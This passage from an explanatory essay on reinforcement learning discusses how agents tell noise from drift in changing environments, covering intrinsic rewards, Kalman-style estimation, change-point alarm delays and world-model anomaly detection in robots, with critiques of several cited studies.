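No single step size suits both targets. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady et al., 2019) tested agents that had to learn both kinds at once. Each of four actions revealed the current value of one target. One target was constant, two were noisy and one drifted, with the same variances as in the table. The drifting target kept changing even when the agent wasn't observing it. A good agent would quickly learn the constant, average out the noise in the noisy targets, and then spend most of its time on the drifting one.

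The team compared fixed step sizes with Autostep, which adjusts the step size using the signs of past errors. If successive errors mostly have the same sign, the estimate lags behind the target, and Autostep keeps the step size large. If the signs keep flipping, the errors are probably noise, and Autostep reduces the step size.

The agents chose actions to earn an internal reward, and the team tried 14 versions of it. Some versions reward improvement, such as a fall in error. Others reward the amount of learning, whether or not the error falls. The simplest of these is weight change, which is how far the estimate has just moved. When the target drifts, the agent has to keep learning just to stop its error from growing. The error doesn't fall, so a reward for improvement averages about zero even though the agent is learning something useful.

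With fixed step sizes, weight change drew the agent to the noisy targets, which is the noisy-TV problem. Oudeyer and colleagues used a progress measure that compares average errors in two time windows. A version of this measure led the agent to the drifting target with only one of 12 combinations of window settings. The right window is hard to find because noise dominates over short periods and drift over long ones. The difference between two outcomes from a noisy target has a variance of 2, however many steps separate them. For the drifting target, this variance grows by 0.1 per step, so it passes 2 only after 20 steps.

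Weight change worked well as a reward when the learners used Autostep. It equals the step size times the size of the error, so it falls to zero for the constant target, where the error disappears, and shrinks for the noisy targets, where the step size shrinks. Both factors stay large only for the drifting target. With this reward, the root-mean-square error was 0.108, the lowest of any reward, compared with 0.124 for the windowed progress measure and 0.292 for squared error. Errors with Autostep were about half those with fixed step sizes. Two other rewards reached 0.109 and 0.110, so most of the gain came from the better learners, not the choice of reward.

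A harder test with eight targets showed clearer differences between the rewards. Weight change again gave the lowest error. An approximation to Bayesian surprise (the information gained from a single outcome) led the agent to watch one target that jumped occasionally almost all the time, and did worse than choosing targets at random.

Linke and colleagues used the true error to choose the settings for each reward, which an agent could not do. They report, however, that Autostep's own setting made little difference. No target in the four-target test was both noisy and drifting, but most real quantities are both.

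### Estimating drift and noise separately

The signs of successive errors hold enough information to measure drift and noise separately. Suppose an agent repeats the same action and records how far it slides each time. The true average μ takes a random step with variance Q between attempts, and each measurement y adds noise with variance R. The difference between two successive measurements is then

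y(t+1) − y(t) = drift step + new noise − old noise

The agent can calculate two quantities from these differences:

- variance of the differences = Q + 2R
- covariance of each difference with the next = −R

The covariance is negative because neighbouring differences share a measurement. If noise makes that measurement too high, the difference before it is too large and the one after it is too small. Drift steps do not reverse in this way, so the drift variance Q does not appear in the covariance. If the variance of the differences is 2.1 and the covariance is −1, the noise variance R is 1 and Q is 2.1 − 2R, or 0.1.

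This takes a lot of data when the drift is small. If noise and drift are both normally distributed with these variances, the standard error of the estimated drift is about 3/√n after n outcomes. After 100 outcomes it is 0.3, which is three times the drift. The agent would need about 3,500 outcomes for the estimate to typically be twice its standard error.

Comparing outcomes that are further apart helps a lot, because only drift accumulates over time. Between outcomes 100 steps apart, drift contributes a variance of 10, while noise still contributes 2. A maximum-likelihood fit, which uses all the gaps at once, would need only about 110 outcomes for the same precision, according to the usual large-sample approximation.

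Once the agent knows Q and R, it can also estimate its model error. The Kalman filter is the best rule for this kind of world, and it adjusts the step size to the agent's current uncertainty. With Q = 0.1 and R = 1, the step size settles at 0.27, and the expected squared error is also 0.27 just after an outcome. This error rises by 0.1 for every step the agent spends elsewhere, so after 100 steps away it is about 10.3. Visit counts don't reflect this growth because they never fall.

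This method assumes that the drift steps are independent of each other and of the noise, and that the noise is independent from one outcome to the next. It fails when noise lasts for several outcomes. Suppose the true average never moves, but each disturbance carries over 90% of its size to the next outcome, and the total noise variance is 1. The differences between successive outcomes then have a variance of 0.2, and adjacent differences have a covariance of −0.01, so the agent would infer a drift variance of 0.18 and almost no noise. It could detect the mistake with a longer record. If the drift were real, the difference between outcomes 100 steps apart would have a variance of about 18, but here that variance never exceeds 2.

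The distinction between noise and a changing world is also less clear when the noise lasts. Suppose the floor in the cell that is wet half the time stays wet or dry for a week at a time. An agent that crosses it every minute sees "right" work 10% of the time for days and then 90% of the time, which looks like a changing world. An agent that crosses it once a year sees unpredictable outcomes with a fixed average. Linke and colleagues point out that any changing world can be treated as a stationary one with a hidden state. Whether the agent should relearn or average depends on how long the hidden state lasts compared with the time between the agent's visits.

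### Learners who confuse the two

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, studied the same problem in people and animals. They call drift *volatility* and noise *stochasticity*. Both make outcomes more variable, but they have opposite effects on the correlation between successive outcomes, which drift raises and noise lowers. They also call for opposite responses, as these two worlds show:

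| | Mostly noise (R = 1, Q = 0.1) | Mostly drift (R = 0.1, Q = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of differences | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Covariance of successive differences | −1 | −0.1 |
| Best step size | 0.27 | 0.95 |

An agent that looks only at how much its outcomes vary cannot tell these worlds apart. If it assumes there is no noise, it treats every surprise as a change and replaces its estimate with each new outcome. In the mostly noisy world, this gives a squared error of 1 instead of 0.27. If it assumes there is no drift, it averages all its outcomes, and after 1,000 of them its squared error is about 33. An agent that keeps a tally learns this way, so in a drifting world it becomes less accurate as its apparent confidence grows.

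Piray and Daw simulated a learner that estimates both noise and drift, along with versions that could estimate only one. When noise increased, the full learner correctly used smaller steps, but the version that treated noise as small and constant used larger ones, because it attributed the extra variation to drift. The version that treated drift as small and constant made the opposite mistake, using smaller steps when drift increased.

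They use this to reconcile two old findings about animals. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if a few shocks were omitted just before the change. Yet animals that received a reward only half the time during training were slower to notice when rewards stopped altogether. In the model, a sudden break in a regular pattern suggests that the world has changed, while outcomes that are irregular from the start suggest noise.

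Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people on a game that varied noise and change separately. Players tried to catch bags dropped by a hidden moving bird while wind blew the bags off course. On average, they adjusted faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 players adjusted faster in stronger wind, as if the bird had moved, and 315 adjusted slower when the bird moved more, as if the wind were the cause. The instructions had told everyone about both the bird and the wind, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar world would first have to consider that there might be two causes.

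### Learning progress after a sudden change

Learning progress compares the present model with an older one. Lopes and colleagues treat their leave-one-out estimate of it as roughly equal to the difference between the two models' losses on all the data. This approximation holds only in a stationary world, so the estimate may be poorly suited to detecting change.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 81 of 90 tosses. Someone then swaps it for another coin, which lands tails ten times in a row. A model that estimates the probability of heads from all the tosses so far gives 0.9 before the swap and 0.81 after the ten tails.

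| Calculation | Loss of old model | Loss of new model | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model on its own data, leave-one-out | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Both models on all 100 tosses | 0.52 | 0.49 | +0.04 |

The two results have opposite signs. The leave-one-out version is negative because a model trained mostly on the old coin predicts the recent tosses poorly. If the tails continue, the result stays negative until about 77 in a row, so an agent that explores where progress is high would avoid the coin just when it most needs to learn about it. The same-data version is positive and about 65 times its usual average for this many tosses, which is a clear sign of change.

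The safety margin that Lopes and colleagues add to the estimate makes the problem worse. At 90% confidence, the margin falls from 0.88 to 0.75 nats after the ten tails, because the losses vary less as tails become less surprising. That drop is more than three times the 0.04 nats that the same-data version gains.

Their agents still recovered when the team rearranged one state's transitions. There are at least two possible reasons. One of their lemmas uses the absolute value of the estimate, so an estimate of −0.16 would encourage exploration. Or the margin may have kept the agents returning to noisy states indefinitely, so they came across the change without having to detect it.

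A more direct test scores the old model on the new outcomes alone. Its total log loss on ten tails is 23 nats, whereas ten tosses of the old coin would give about 3.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. This is overwhelming evidence of a change, but both versions of the progress estimate dilute it by averaging over 100 tosses.

After detecting the change, the agent also has to adapt to it. If it keeps its old tally, it will need about 1,530 tails in a row before it gives heads a probability below 5%. To adapt in a reasonable time, it has to discard the old outcomes or reduce their weight, which would be a mistake if the ten tails had come up by chance.

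### The delay before an alarm

Any alarm for change has to balance false alarms against delay. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes this trade-off as the main concern of change-point methods in reinforcement learning. A standard result in statistics gives the approximate delay of the best possible alarm when false alarms are rare:

average delay = ln N / KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old

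Here N is the average number of attempts between false alarms. The formula assumes that the agent knows both sets of probabilities and only has to find out when the switch happened. For one false alarm in 10,000 attempts, it gives these delays:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 327 |

The success rate drops by 0.3 in each of the first two rows, but the agent needs almost four times as many attempts to detect the drop in the noisier cell. If "right" had always worked, a single failure would be enough to reveal the change. Until it detects the change, the agent plans with a model whose error it underestimates. If it has stopped visiting the cell, it won't detect the change at all.

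Large changes to robots are often easy to see. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) compared a trained Dreamer model's predictions over 16 steps with what then happened. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walker dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each fall. When they tripled the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow, the average error more than doubled.

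Other changes "could not be distinguished from noise" in the average error, but they often showed up in individual measurements. A fault in one joint mainly affected the measurements closest to it, while a global change such as stronger gravity caused small errors in many measurements. An agent could therefore detect more changes by monitoring each measurement separately, but it would also raise more false alarms unless it set a stricter threshold for each one.

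### Gradual drift and the boiling frog

Slow changes are harder to detect. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied sensors that gradually go wrong in four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. A neural network predicted each robot's next readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. One type of detector checked the squared prediction error for a high smoothed average, another for high variance, and a third for individual errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of their normal range.

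Each detector had a sharp threshold rate of drift, below which it almost never raised an alarm and slightly above which it almost always did. For the detector based on the smoothed average, the threshold in HalfCheetah was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the settings. Networks of very different sizes gave almost the same thresholds. The Hopper model had by far the smallest normal error of the four models but the highest threshold.

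Hong concludes that the model absorbs slower drift as normal variation, but the length of the test may be part of the reason this drift went undetected. A steady drift at half the threshold rate reaches the same size after twice as many steps, so a longer test might have detected it. The networks were also frozen. A model that kept learning could gradually fit the faulty readings, and its prediction error might never rise.

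The one-legged Hopper often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector fired because each needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper also fell in about half the runs with almost no drift, so drift did not cause every fall. Still, the result shows that a reliable alarm can come too late to be useful.

In every robot, all the detectors missed an offset that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, even at the strongest setting. Hong's explanation is that the positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift and no detector could find it.

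The explanation does not fit the way the detectors work, because they use squared errors. If the normal error is e and the offset adds g to it, the squared error becomes

(e + g)² = e² + 2eg + g²

If e and g are unrelated, the middle term averages to zero over a full cycle. The last term, g², is positive whether g is positive or negative, so its average is positive. When g is a sine wave of amplitude ε, that average is ε²/2.

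A difference in size explains much more. At setting ε, the linear offset after t steps is ε × t, while the sine wave never exceeds ε. By the end of the test, the linear offset is 700 times as large as the sine wave's peak at the same setting. Hong reports how much each kind of drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's prediction error at ε = 0.01:

| | Linear drift | Sinusoidal drift |
|---|---|---|
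| Largest offset | 7 | 0.01 |
| Average squared offset | 16 | 0.00005 |
| Power of the prediction error, relative to normal | 201.6 | 0.8 |

HalfCheetah's normal squared error is about 0.16, so the sine wave is far too small to detect at this setting, even if nothing cancels.

Size may not explain everything. At the strongest setting, ε = 0.5, the sine wave has an average squared offset of 0.125, the same as that of a linear drift of about 0.0009 per step. In three of the robots, the more sensitive detectors caught linear drifts weaker than that. Perhaps a lasting offset changes how a robot moves and takes it into situations missing from the model's training data, while an offset that reverses every 50 steps does not. Hong would have to compare the two kinds of drift at equal size to find out.

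The detectors also discard the sign of the errors. A slow sine wave would tend to push the errors to one side for 50 steps and then to the other, so successive errors would be correlated even if their average size barely changed. The same kind of correlation separates drift from noise when an average moves at random. Hong did not test a detector that measures this correlation, so the claim that periodic drift is invisible goes beyond the evidence.

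False alarms are another difficulty. In Hong's study, some detectors fired in 12 to 44% of Walker2d runs with almost no drift. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because a drift of 0.0001 per step still produces an offset of 0.07 by the end of the run. But CUSUM, a classical change-point method, raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs with no drift at all. It assumes that normal errors have a steady distribution, whereas a learned model's errors rise and fall with the robot's situation. An agent that monitors the world for change therefore also needs to estimate where its model was already inaccurate.

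### Relearning, waiting or ignoring the sensor

An agent can correctly detect an unusual prediction error and still not know how to respond. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the prediction error jumped, then returned to normal once the quadcopter had regained its balance. Its dynamics had not changed, so it had no reason to relearn them. At the moment of impact, however, the error could equally have come from a broken motor. Domberg and Schildbach stress that a prediction error shows only a deviation from the model's prediction, not the deviation's source or importance.

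One solution is to correct the model at two speeds. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's model a fast correction that loses 20% of its strength at every step and a slow one that accumulates errors and does not fade. A brief knock should mainly affect the fast correction, while a heavy load the robot has just picked up should affect both. In tests on two robot arms and Hopper, the state behind the slow correction moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it. It moved no farther after a brief disturbance than before one.

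The model also predicted better than ten others. In simulation, its error averaged over forecasts of up to 40 steps was 16 to 34% lower than that of the strongest competitor. But Zhang and colleagues trained the corrections on simulated examples of changing loads, friction and motor strength, so the model had learned in advance what lasting changes tend to look like. Its lead was at least 5.9% when they made changes to HalfCheetah larger or smaller than any in training, and at least 13.1% on recordings of real aircraft with faults. These results are encouraging and show that the designer's examples were useful, but they don't show that an agent can learn to tell noise from lasting changes through its own experience alone.

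A faulty sensor may also cause the surprising outcome. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that an agent with imperfect perception may see a changing world while the underlying physics stays the same. Relearning would then be harmful because the agent would fit its model to the fault.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues have the agent reject very surprising observations. An agent with several sensors looks for the combination that agrees best with its model's predictions and ignores the other sensors. An agent with only one sensor discards any image that its model reconstructs with an error more than five standard deviations above normal, and relies on its own predictions until the images improve. In simulated driving, this method kept performance higher than the alternatives did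 when cameras suffered from glare, jitter or other faults.

Rejecting surprising images is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues do with a large error, and either response can be wrong. If the road has really changed, an agent that rejects these images will drive by an outdated model, and the larger the change, the more firmly it will reject the evidence. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test this case, since they corrupted the sensors but did not change the world. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) also compares observations with a model's predictions, but uses the mismatch to detect sudden changes in either the observations or the dynamics, without separating them.

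Comparing several sensors can help an agent tell a faulty sensor from a changed world. If a camera image is surprising while the radar and wheel sensors behave as predicted, the camera is probably at fault. If all of them suddenly disagree with the model in a way that fits a slippery road, the road has probably changed. This works only if the sensors don't all fail together, and in the tests with several sensors, at least one was always unaffected. If the camera is the only sensor, a fault and a changed world can produce exactly the same images. The agent should then slow down or stop if it can do so safely, since both relearning and carrying on could make things worse.
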